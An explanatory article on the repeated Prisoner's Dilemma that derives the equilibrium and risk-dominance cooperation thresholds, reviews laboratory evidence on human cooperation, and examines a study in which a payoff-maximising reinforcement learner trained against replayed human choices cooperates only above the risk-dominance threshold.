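# Payoff-maximising reinforcement learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: why they defect below the cooperation threshold and cooperate above it

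## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and how a reinforcement learner plays it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player scores higher by betraying the other, but both score lower if both betray than if neither does. Economists and biologists use it as the simplest model of a conflict between private advantage and joint benefit. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, list competing firms, overused commons and team production among the situations it captures. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a betrayal now can lower a player's later scores, so cooperation may be the better choice even for a player who cares only about its total score. Researchers can use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, to check whether a program that only maximises its score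 learns to cooperate from experience alone.

### One round

Both players choose at the same moment, either to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Four payoffs describe the game, and Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give them their usual names. T is the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, chose T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, in points worth a tenth of a penny each. A player's own points are then:

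| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 90 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 120 | 40 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 120 points and cooperating earns 90. If the partner defects, defecting earns 40 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, by 30 points in the first case and 40 in the second. Game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. The partner faces the same payoffs and has the same reason to defect, so each earns 40 when both could have earned 90 by cooperating.

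Researchers often add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which these payoffs meet (180 > 120). It ensures that players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would earn each player an average of 60 points a round, compared with 90 for mutual cooperation.

### Many rounds, with a random end

Repeating the game is not enough to produce cooperation. If both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, they defect in the tenth, as they would in a one-round game. Since they will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they also defect in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

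Experimenters get around this with a random ending, a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette trace to Roth and Murnighan's work of 1978. After every round, the game continues with a known probability δ and stops with probability 1 − δ. A *supergame* is one complete run against one opponent, however long it lasts. No round is certain to be the last, so the backward argument has no starting point. Because δ stays the same throughout, a pair that has already played five rounds can expect just as many more as a pair that has played one.

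The expected length follows from adding up the chances that each round takes place. The first always does, the second does with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on:

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ)

Blonski and colleagues used three values of δ. At 0.4 a supergame lasts 1.67 rounds on average, at 0.55 it lasts 2.22, and at 0.85 it lasts 6.67.

The same δ works as a discount factor, the weight that a player puts on the next round's points relative to this round's. At δ = 0.85 the third round has a 0.72 chance of being played, so 90 points in that round are worth about 65 at the outset. At δ = 0.4 the chance is 0.16 and they are worth about 14. A player's expected total is the first payoff, plus δ times the second, plus δ² times the third, and so on. A player in an endless game who weighted each round's points by δ relative to the round before would calculate the same total.

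The equivalence requires players to be risk neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff, and people may not be. Fréchette and Yuksel compared several ways of implementing the same δ in the laboratory, some with explicit discounting of payoffs, and their subjects cooperated most under the plain random ending. The equivalence does hold for a program built to maximise an expected total.

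If the payoff is the same every round, the series sums to that payoff divided by 1 − δ. Unbroken mutual cooperation is therefore worth 150 points at δ = 0.4, 200 at δ = 0.55 and 600 at δ = 0.85. Unbroken mutual defection is worth about 67, 89 and 267 points at the same values of δ.

### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy for the repeated game is a complete plan. It specifies, as García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, define it, which action to play given the history of play. Endlessly many such plans exist, and four of them do most of the work in this field:

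- **Always defect** never cooperates, whatever happens.
- **Grim trigger** opens with cooperation and keeps cooperating until somebody defects, after which it defects for the rest of the supergame.
- **Tit-for-tat** opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's previous move.
- **Win-stay lose-shift** cooperates if and only if both players made the same move in the previous round, which is how *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) defines it.

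The last name describes how the strategy responds to its payoffs. If 120 and 90 count as wins and 40 and 0 as losses, the strategy repeats a move that won and switches away from one that lost. It became prominent under the name Pavlov when *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

The strategies differ in what they do once cooperation has broken down:

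| Last round (own move, partner's move) | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | D | C | C | C |
| C, D | D | D | D | D |
| D, C | D | D | C | D |
| D, D | D | D | D | C |

Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger and tit-for-tat lose out only in the first round and defect from then on. Win-stay lose-shift, if it opens with cooperation, cooperates every second round and gets nothing in return.

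Two strategies form an *equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing strategy alone. Two always-defectors are in equilibrium at any δ, because a player who cooperated for a round would get 0 instead of 40, and the partner would keep defecting.

A pair of grim-trigger players can also be an equilibrium. At δ = 0.85, following grim trigger is worth 600 points. Defecting in the first round earns 120 at once and then at most 40 a round, for a total of about 347, so neither player wants to deviate. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but the margin is only about three points (150 against roughly 147).

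Game theory alone does not determine what the players will do, because the repeated game can have many equilibria. García and Traulsen point out that tit-for-tat and always defect are both equilibria once δ is large enough. The folk theorem states that if the players are patient enough, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the mutual-defection payoff can arise in some equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, concludes that reporting that "two agents reached an equilibrium" therefore conveys almost nothing in this game. Which equilibrium they reach depends on how they choose or learn.

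### Reinforcement learning in this game

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for many game theory concepts. Garrido-Merchán matches the payoff to the *reward*, the strategy to the *policy*, and the history of play to the *state*.

In practice, the state is the part of the history that the program stores. The learners in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) store both players' moves from the previous round, which gives four states, one for each row of the table above. This one-round memory is enough to carry out any of the four strategies. A learner that plays separate supergames needs a fifth state for the opening round, which has no previous moves.

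For each state and each action the learner stores a *Q-value*, a running estimate of the total discounted payoff from taking that action there and playing on. Five states and two actions make ten numbers. At the start they carry no information. After every round the learner adjusts one of them, and Blonski and colleagues use this rule:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + δ × value of the next state)

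Here s is the state, a is the action taken, and α is the *learning rate*, the share of the old estimate that each new experience replaces. The value of the next state is the average of the two Q-values stored there, weighted by how likely the learner is to take each action. (This version goes by the name Expected SARSA. The better-known Q-learning rule uses the larger of the two Q-values.)

Take δ = 0.85 and α = 0.05, and suppose that partway through training both opening moves have a Q-value of 400. The learner opens with defection and the partner cooperates, for a reward of 120. The next state is "I defected, my partner cooperated". Say the Q-values stored there are 290 for cooperating and 310 for defecting, and the learner is still choosing between them at random, so that the state is worth 300. The new experience puts the value of opening with defection at

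120 + 0.85 × 300 = 375,

and the update moves the old estimate a twentieth of the way towards it:

0.95 × 400 + 0.05 × 375 = 398.75.

If the learner had opened with cooperation, the reward would have been only 90. But if the state after mutual cooperation is worth 450, the same arithmetic gives 90 + 0.85 × 450 = 472.5, and the Q-value of opening with cooperation rises to about 403.6, which is higher than the estimate for defection despite the lower immediate payoff. The learner has no concept of trust or retaliation. The partner's response to a defection affects it only through the values stored for later states.

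A small learning rate is useful because partners are erratic. One lucky defection should not overturn the lesson of a hundred unlucky ones.

The learner also needs *exploration*, which means sometimes trying actions that look bad, because it never corrects the Q-value of an action it never takes. The most common method is ε-greedy choice, which *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) uses. With a small probability ε the learner picks at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Blonski and colleagues use a smoother rule, in which play starts completely random and increasingly favours the better-scoring action as training goes on.

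Exploration can be difficult in this game. In the 2021 simulations, a learner played one long game, without restarts, against a partner using grim trigger. The learner's first defection ended the partner's cooperation for good, so the state "I defected, my partner cooperated" occurred exactly once and mutual cooperation never returned. The learner therefore had very little experience from which to estimate the value of either state. Playing a series of separate supergames eases the problem because the learner starts each one with a clean record.

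If the partner's strategy stays fixed, the learner faces a one-player problem, and its Q-values converge to the correct values given enough exploration and a suitably shrinking learning rate. Garrido-Merchán works through the case of tit-for-tat, where the partner's next move depends only on the learner's last move. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.85, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner who is about to cooperate is worth 600, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 553.5. A learner that gets these two numbers roughly right will cooperate, which is a best response, without having to infer its partner's motives. When the partner is also learning, convergence is no longer guaranteed, because each player's estimates describe an opponent who has since changed.

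### What "self-interested" means

Blonski and colleagues call their learner a "self-interested optimizer", meaning that its reward is only its own payoff. When the learner defects against a cooperator, it receives a reward of 120, and the partner's payoff of zero doesn't affect that reward. The learner gets no bonus for equal outcomes and no penalty for breaking a run of cooperation.

The learner's reward is its own payoff, so it lacks the concern for how others fare that people may well have. García and Traulsen mention such social preferences as one possible immediate explanation of human cooperation. If the reward were instead the sum of both players' points, cooperating with a cooperator would score 180 against 120 for defecting, and cooperating with a defector would score 120 against 80. Cooperation would then be the better choice in a single round whatever the other player did, and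 there would be no dilemma. With the learner's own payoff as the reward, cooperation can emerge only if it raises the learner's own later income.

Blonski and colleagues trained a payoff-maximising reinforcement learner against an algorithm that replays the recorded choices of human players. The learner never opened a supergame with cooperation at δ = 0.4 or δ = 0.55, and always did at δ = 0.85. Game theorists had derived a cooperation threshold of δ = 0.583 from the payoffs alone, but the learner was not given this threshold.

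## Two thresholds: when cooperation is possible and when it is worth the risk

Game theorists have two answers for how likely another round must be before cooperation makes sense. The older answer, 0.375 for payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0, assumes that a player is certain its partner will cooperate. The cooperation threshold δ*, 0.583 for the same payoffs, assumes that the player has no idea whether its partner will cooperate. Both come from comparing grim trigger with always defect.

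### When cooperation can be an equilibrium

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and the player knows it. Cooperating throughout earns R/(1 − δ) in total, while defecting in the first round earns T at once and at most P in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

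With the running payoffs, the threshold is 30/80 = 0.375. Postponing the defection to a later round doesn't change the comparison, because the future looks the same after every round of mutual cooperation. Switching to another cooperative strategy doesn't lower the threshold either. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that grim trigger is the harshest available punishment, so no other strategy can deter a defection that grim trigger can't.

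The condition is easier to read in another form:

δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P) ≥ T − R.

The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of rounds after the current one. Mutual cooperation gives a player 50 points more than mutual defection in each of those rounds, while defecting now gains 30 points once. Cooperation therefore yields at least as many points as defection if the player expects at least 0.6 further rounds.

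Economists have used this threshold for decades, for instance to judge whether firms can sustain a cartel. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, note that applied work often assumes players will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

The formula omits the sucker's payoff S because a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate doesn't risk receiving it. S could be 0 or −1,000 and the threshold would still be 0.375. Blonski and colleagues call this an "obvious deficiency", and the payoffs at δ = 0.4 show why. Against a grim-trigger partner, playing grim trigger earns only about three points more than always defecting. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger earns about 27 points and always defecting earns 67, a loss of 40. Cooperation is an equilibrium here, but a player would need to expect twelve grim-trigger partners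 for every always-defector to break even by playing grim trigger.

### Adding the risk of cooperating alone

Now let the partner be equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, and let the player choose between the same two strategies. There are four possible supergame totals for the player:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
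| **Player always defects** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Since both columns are equally likely, the better strategy is the one whose row has the larger sum. Grim trigger is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

The term δP/(1 − δ) stands on both sides and drops out. Multiplying the rest by 1 − δ and collecting terms leaves

R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S),

and therefore

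δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S) = δ*.

The running payoffs give (30 + 40)/120 = 7/12, or about 0.583.

A grim-trigger player who meets an always-defector loses P − S = 40 points in the first round and nothing after that, whatever δ is. Its gain from meeting another grim-trigger player rises with δ, from about 3 points at δ = 0.4 to 31 at 0.55 and 253 at 0.85. At δ* the gain is exactly 40, equal to the loss. At δ = 0.55, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium by a comfortable margin, but it earns slightly less on average than always defecting (124 points compared with 129).

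In terms of further rounds, the condition becomes

δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P) ≥ (T − R) + (P − S).

This condition differs from the equilibrium condition only in the last term. Future rounds must now make up for both the 30 points that the player forgoes by not exploiting a cooperator and the 40 that it risks against a defector, which takes 1.4 further rounds instead of 0.6. If S fell from 0 to −120, δ* would rise to 0.79 and the equilibrium threshold would not change. The two thresholds would converge if S rose towards P.

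### Risk dominance and the axioms

The fifty-fifty comparison comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who in 1988 proposed *risk dominance* as a way of choosing between equilibria. In a symmetric game with two strategies, each a best response to itself, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against an opponent who plays each with equal probability. The equal odds represent a player who has no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder state that they do not intend these odds as a realistic assumption about a population.

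To apply risk dominance to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, we reduce the game to two strategies, grim trigger and always defect. Grim trigger is a reasonable choice because it risk-dominates always defect whenever any cooperative strategy does, a result by Blonski and Spagnolo cited in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat would give the same four totals and the same δ*. Win-stay lose-shift would do worse, since it keeps returning to cooperation against an always-defector. Blonski and Spagnolo's *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (2015) defines a measure of how risky a cooperative equilibrium is compared with the safe one in which everyone defects, and this measure reaches zero at δ*.

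Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same number without mentioning beliefs. They wrote down properties that a sensible criterion for cooperation ought to have and proved that only one criterion has them all. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, summarises their five axioms:

- Rescaling all payoffs, or adding a constant to them, changes nothing.
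- A higher δ favours cooperation.
- Cooperation disappears as S falls without limit.
- The criterion adds up separate contributions from R − P, T − R and P − S.
- T − R and P − S carry the same weight.

The axiom about S is enough to rule out the equilibrium threshold. The most debatable axiom is equal weights, which corresponds to the assumption of equal odds in the other derivation. Anyone who doubts that a player should treat grim trigger and always defect as equally likely has the same reason to doubt that the temptation and the risk should count equally.

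### The threshold for any belief

Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaces the equal odds with a belief that the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and always defect with probability 1 − p. Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P simplifies the algebra by making mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 1 + g, where g = (T − R)/(R − P) is the gain from defecting, and cooperating alone earns −l, where l = (P − S)/(R − P) is the loss. With the running payoffs, g = 30/50 = 0.6 and l = 40/50 = 0.8.

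Grim trigger now earns 1/(1 − δ) with probability p and −l with probability 1 − p. Always defect earns 1 + g with probability p and otherwise nothing. Grim trigger is at least as good when

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)l ≥ p(1 + g),

which holds when δ is at least

[p(g − l) + l] / [p(1 + g − l) + l].

Setting p = 1 removes l and leaves g/(1 + g), the equilibrium threshold. Setting p = 1/2 leaves (g + l)/(1 + g + l), which is δ*. For the running payoffs, other beliefs give other thresholds:

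| Belief that the partner plays grim trigger | Lowest δ at which grim trigger pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.583 |
| 75% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.375 |

The formula can be rearranged as δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + l × (1 − p)/p. The loss l is therefore weighted by the odds of meeting a defector, and l and g have equal weight only when those odds are even.

The same relation can answer the reverse question: for a given δ, how confident must a player be before grim trigger pays? Solving for p gives

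p = (1 − δ)l / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − l)].

The value p is the size of the *basin of attraction of always defect*. The name comes from imagining a population in which players drift towards whichever of the two strategies currently earns more. If the share playing grim trigger starts below p, everyone ends up defecting. For the running payoffs, the basin covers 92% of possible beliefs at δ = 0.4, 56% at 0.55 and 14% at 0.85. At δ* it covers exactly half. Below the equilibrium threshold it covers all beliefs, because always defect earns more than grim trigger whatever a player believes.

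The basin and the distance from a threshold can rank games differently. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, one game was 0.42 above its equilibrium threshold and another was 0.35 above. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player needed to be 38% confident that the partner would cooperate in the first game, but only 27% confident in the second.

### Semi-grim strategies

Breitmoser found an equilibrium that comes into existence at exactly δ*. It shows what a pair of players could do differently at that point, which neither risk dominance nor the axioms indicate. Players in this equilibrium use *semi-grim* strategies. They are likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation and unlikely to after mutual defection. After a round in which only one player cooperated, both cooperate with the same intermediate probability, whichever of them defected.

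In this equilibrium each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every state. At the threshold, players always cooperate after mutual cooperation and always defect after mutual defection. Defecting against a partner who is about to cooperate gains 30 points now, so for the player to be indifferent it must lose 30 points of future value. Cooperating with a partner who is about to defect loses 40 points now, so it must gain 40 points of future value. These two amounts add up to the difference in future value between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is δ/(1 − δ) × 50. Setting that equal to 70 gives δ = 7/12 again. After a round in which only one player cooperated, each player cooperates with probability 40/70, or 0.57.

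*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) gives the formula in payoffs as [(T − R) + (P − S)]/(T − S), which is identical to δ*. With the paper's payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, the semi-grim equilibrium appears at 24/37, or about 0.65, and the probability of cooperating after a one-sided round is 17/24. The paper also gives a lower threshold, (P − S)/(R − S), for equilibria that keep the indifference but let the two players respond differently after a one-sided round. This threshold is 0.57 in the paper's game and would be 0.44 with the running payoffs. The match with δ* therefore depends on requiring both players to respond in the same way after a one-sided round.

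People do seem to play this way. Breitmoser reanalysed about 37,000 decisions by 748 subjects in four experiments. On average, they cooperated about 90% of the time after mutual cooperation, 10% after mutual defection and 30% after a one-sided round, with no systematic difference between the player who had defected and the one who hadn't. The equilibrium explains changes in play less well. One version of it implies that players should cooperate less after mutual cooperation as δ rises, but subjects cooperated more. Subjects also showed this semi-grim pattern in games where the equilibrium doesn't exist.

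### How well δ* predicts human play

The natural test is to change only S. δ* implies that lowering S reduces cooperation, while the equilibrium threshold implies no change. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo designed their 2011 experiments around cases in which the two criteria disagree, and cooperation changed in the direction δ* implies. In one of their games, δ was 0.75. The gain from defection was g = 1, which put the equilibrium threshold at 0.5, but the loss from cooperating alone was l = 8, which raised δ* to 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey lists that game among those where cooperation reached only very low levels. Andres later repeated the manipulation with new subjects and found that raising S increased cooperation, whether or not players could talk beforehand.

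Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment of 2011 varied the reward for mutual cooperation instead. Their 266 students at New York University each played between 23 and 77 supergames, with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The last two columns show how often they opened a supergame with cooperation:

| R | Equilibrium threshold | δ* | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
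| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

With R = 32 and δ = 0.75, or R = 40 and δ = 0.5, cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and only about a quarter or a fifth of opening moves were cooperative. The game with R = 48 and δ = 0.5 lies above both thresholds, yet most opening moves were still defections.

The groups diverged with experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, the share of cooperative openings fell from 29% in the first ten rounds of a session to under 6% after a hundred more rounds. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the share fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was risk dominant, the share rose from 47% to 71%, although cooperation ended lower than it began in three of those nine sessions.

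The survey pools 15 papers, 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, and 2,415 subjects. By the seventh supergame, 56% of opening moves were cooperative where cooperation was risk dominant and 16% where it was not. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as little as they do in one-round games, which suggests that the equilibrium threshold is a poor predictor of cooperation. Cooperation rates were sometimes well below half even when δ was above δ*. They were only 30% and 35% in two games with δ = 0.875 and δ* = 0.8, compared with 86% in a game with the same δ and a δ* of 0.4. By the fifteenth supergame, each extra 0.1 of δ above δ* was associated with about 17 percentage points more cooperation, while below δ* the slope was indistinguishable from zero.

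Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder extended the data to 161 sessions and counted all rounds, not only the opening ones. Cooperation averaged 10.5% when δ was below the equilibrium threshold, 18.6% when it was between the two thresholds and 53.6% when it was above δ*. They also predicted each session's cooperation rate using data from other sessions. A straight line fitted to δ − δ* had 63% less squared error than predicting the same average for every session. The best machine-learning method, which used many more variables, had 72% less.

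Their model of how subjects learn suggests that the threshold predicts cooperation mainly through what subjects experience as they play. The threshold has little effect in the first supergame. In the model, 43% of people open with cooperation when δ equals δ*, and only 53% do when δ exceeds it by 0.3. Later choices depend on what those openings earn. In a game played exactly at δ*, five rounds of mutual cooperation raise a player's chance of opening the next supergame with cooperation from 43% to 66%. If the player instead defects alone in the first round and both players defect after that, the chance falls to 31%. By the last supergame, the model attributes about 88% of the variation between games to such experience. In real sessions, cooperation tended to fall over time when δ was below δ*, to hold at around half when δ was up to 0.15 above it, and to rise beyond that. Luck can decide the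 outcome close to the threshold, and even after 10,000 simulated supergames, cooperation rates in intermediate games ranged from 0% to 79%.

Later studies tested the idea outside the standard game. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had groups of two to nine people play a version whose payoffs kept the equilibrium threshold the same for every group size. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. In another experiment, which randomly altered some of the players' intended moves, the results did not support risk dominance calculated with tit-for-tat. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, recalculated risk dominance with a different cooperative strategy, which they call Payback, and found that it could explain the results. Changing the strategy is reasonable,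 since random changes to moves affect which strategies are sensible, but a fit found after the change is weaker evidence for risk dominance than a fit with the original strategy would have been.

### Cooperation below the threshold

δ* is wrong as a law of human behaviour. People's cooperation rate rises gradually with δ instead of jumping from zero to a high level at δ*. Nearly a fifth of moves between the two thresholds are cooperative, although Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo's axioms, read literally, imply that everyone defects below δ*.

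The usual reply is that δ* is a criterion for selecting among equilibria. Cooperation and defection are both equilibria anywhere above the lower threshold, and the criterion picks out the less risky one. It does not specify how many people will have settled on that equilibrium by a given supergame. Accepting this reply means giving up the literal reading of the axioms, but it preserves a claim that the data could have contradicted, that S matters and in which direction.

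The belief formula makes the reply more convincing. People presumably differ in how much they trust a stranger. With the running payoffs, someone who thinks that 60% of partners play grim trigger should cooperate at δ = 0.55, while someone who thinks that 20% do should cooperate only once δ is almost 0.8. Even if each person switched abruptly, the average cooperation rate across many such people would still rise smoothly with δ.

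Beliefs can't explain cooperation below the equilibrium threshold, where always defecting is better than grim trigger whatever the partner does. Its decline in the 2011 sessions indicates that some of this cooperation comes from inexperience. Some may also come from preferences. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* builds a theory of repeated games on the assumption that each player has a taste for cooperation, and reports experimental evidence for the theory. Such a taste would change the payoffs in the formulas. If exploiting a cooperator felt 15 points worse to a player than its cash value, that player's effective temptation payoff would be 105 and δ* would be 0.52, so cooperating at δ = 0.55 would be the better bet.

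## The learner trained against imitated humans

Training a reinforcement learner on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma takes more than a thousand supergames, but each of Blonski and colleagues' human participants played ten. The researchers therefore recorded people playing one another and wrote a program, the *imitator*, that replays the recorded choices. They trained their learner, the *optimiser*, against the imitator separately at δ = 0.4, 0.55 and 0.85, each time using choices recorded at that δ. This produced three learned policies.

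The study dates from November 2024 and seems to have a later version. Universität Würzburg's *Forschung* page lists a manuscript by the same five authors, *Cooperation and Predictability in Human-Algorithm Interaction*, which the RAND Journal of Economics has asked them to revise and resubmit. Details may have changed since the 2024 text.

### Replaying recorded people

At the start of each supergame the imitator picks one person at random from the roughly 300 recorded at that δ, and it copies that person until the supergame ends. For each move it looks up what the person did in comparable situations:

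1. If the person once faced exactly the same history of play, the imitator picks at random among the moves they made there. Someone who cooperated in three out of four such cases yields a 75% chance of cooperation.
2. If the person never faced that history, the imitator picks among the moves they made whenever the last round had the same outcome.
3. If the person never saw that outcome either, the imitator picks among the moves that all participants made after it.

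The history before an opening move is always empty, so the imitator can draw on all ten of a person's openings. If the person cooperated in six of them, the imitator opens with cooperation 60% of the time. Later moves rest on less data. At δ = 0.4, ten supergames contain only about seven rounds after the opening, spread across four possible outcomes of the previous round. Blonski and colleagues describe the third step as rare, but it is presumably more common at δ = 0.4 than at δ = 0.85, where ten supergames contain about 57 later rounds.

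Copying one person for a whole supergame preserves differences between people. Suppose half of a population always cooperates and the other half always defects. The average cooperation rate is 50%, the same as if everyone tossed a coin each round. But in the divided population, a learner can use a partner's first move to predict all the later ones.

The imitator does not change with experience. It mixes a person's early and late supergames, and it would open with cooperation just as often after a thousand encounters with a defector. The real participants adapted, and below δ* they opened with cooperation less and less often as the session went on. The optimiser had an easier task than a learner facing live people, because its opponents stayed the same throughout training.

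The copy also seems less faithful after the opening. Blonski and colleagues report that when two imitators played each other in simulations, defection was the most common action at all three values of δ. Yet the recorded participants cooperated in 60% of all rounds at δ = 0.85. Blonski and colleagues do not comment on the difference. One possible cause is the fallback steps. When an imitator moves from exact histories to looser matches, it may break off a run of cooperation that the person would have continued.

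### Choosing what to store

The optimiser's designers had to decide which parts of the history its states should record. A learner with too few states has to treat situations that call for different moves as the same, but if it has too many, some states hardly ever occur and their Q-values rest on a handful of experiences. Blonski and colleagues trained versions with up to 65 states, let each one play against the imitator, and kept the version that earned the most.

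The winner had 17 states, one for the opening and 16 that combine the outcome of the first round (four possibilities) with the outcome of the previous round (another four). In the state CC CD, for example, both players cooperated in the first round, and in the previous round the learner cooperated while its partner defected. There are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 policies that pick one definite action in each state, compared with 32 for a learner whose only states are the opening and the four outcomes of the previous round.

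Blonski and colleagues note that this choice fits earlier research on human play, including the work of Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder. It fits their model only partly, because in that model people's moves after the first round depend only on the previous round, which gives no reason to store the first round as well. The learner does have a reason to store it here, because the imitator plays as the same person for the whole supergame. Its first move therefore remains a clue to what kind of person it is, even if that person never thinks back to the first round.

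The payoff contest is weaker evidence about the value of longer memories. If a larger set of states includes all the distinctions of a smaller one, its best policy can't earn less, because the learner can ignore the extra information. If a learner with more states loses, either its states omit a useful distinction that the smaller set makes, or it didn't learn its best policy in the time available.

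### Training

The learning rule is Expected SARSA, the update described earlier, with α as the learning rate. The letters stand for state, action, reward, state, action. To turn Q-values into choices, the optimiser uses the *logit* rule:

probability of cooperating in state s = e^(γQ(s,C)) / [e^(γQ(s,C)) + e^(γQ(s,D))]

The parameter γ controls how strongly the learner favours the action with the higher Q-value. For a given γ, the probability of cooperating depends only on the difference between the two Q-values. If the Q-value of cooperating is 10 points higher than that of defecting, the learner cooperates with probability 50% at γ = 0, 73% at γ = 0.1 and 99.3% at γ = 0.5.

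Both γ and α follow a fixed schedule:

| Supergames | γ | α |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 (random play) | 0.05 |
| 101 to 1,000 | rises by 0.01 per supergame, reaching 9 | 0.05 |
| After 1,000 | keeps rising | falls at a rate of 0.005 per supergame |

The learner explores during the random phase. The learning rate α falls later so that the Q-values can settle. At δ = 0.4, opening with defection earns 120 or 40 points, depending on which person the imitator is copying. If α stayed at 0.05, this variation alone would keep the Q-value swinging by about six points around its average, however long training went on. The decay rate of 0.005 must mean that α falls by half a percent of its current value each supergame, since subtracting 0.005 each time would bring it to zero after ten supergames. It would then halve about every 140 supergames.

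After 1,000 supergames, the program starts checking whether the learner has converged. It compares the current probabilities of cooperation with those from 100 supergames earlier and treats training as complete once none differs by more than a millionth.

A learner can pass this test without finding the best policy, because its choices also stop changing when α becomes tiny. Blonski and colleagues therefore repeated the training from many starting values and with random shocks, and adjusted the schedule until the runs reliably ended at the same policy. They then simulated the final policy against the imitator and report that it earned the maximum payoff. They do not give the number of runs or the margin over other policies.

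These checks matter more than they would against a single fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat. The learner can't see which person the imitator has drawn, and two people with different plans can produce the same state. The usual guarantee that Q-values converge to the correct values assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and here it doesn't. The claim that the optimiser is optimal therefore rests on the repeated runs and simulations, and it covers only policies based on the 17 states and played against these recordings.

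### The opening move

Blonski and colleagues summarise their finding as "cooperates if and only if δ > δ*". This is accurate for the opening move, where the learner always defected at the two values of δ below δ* and always cooperated at δ = 0.85.

The match was more exact than expected. The participants whom the imitator copied opened with cooperation about 41%, 53% and 77% of the time at the three values of δ, and the two lower rates exceeded those in several earlier laboratory experiments. These rates do not resemble a jump from zero to one. Neither the participants nor the learner knew of δ*, yet the learner arrived at the choice recommended by the theory by playing against opponents that did not follow it.

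A learner may defect against a cooperative training population because cooperative partners are profitable to exploit. At δ = 0.4, opening with defection against this population earns about 73 points in the first round, and opening with cooperation earns about 37. At δ = 0.85, the figures are about 101 and 69. Defection starts more than 30 points ahead in both cases, so cooperation is the better opening only if the partner's later behaviour makes up the difference. At δ = 0.4, an average of two thirds of a round remains for that to happen.

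The match is also looser than "if and only if" suggests. The study used one set of payoffs and three values of δ, none of them between 0.55 and 0.85, so a learner that switched to cooperation at 0.6 would have produced the same result as one that switched at 0.8. The result does exclude a learner that cooperates whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium, since that learner would have cooperated at all three values, which lie above the equilibrium threshold of 0.375.

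### The rest of the policy

The other 16 states follow no such rule. In most, the probability of cooperating converged to zero, and in some it stayed between zero and one. Even at δ = 0.85, only "a couple" of the probabilities converged to one, so "cooperates" does not accurately describe the optimiser's whole policy.

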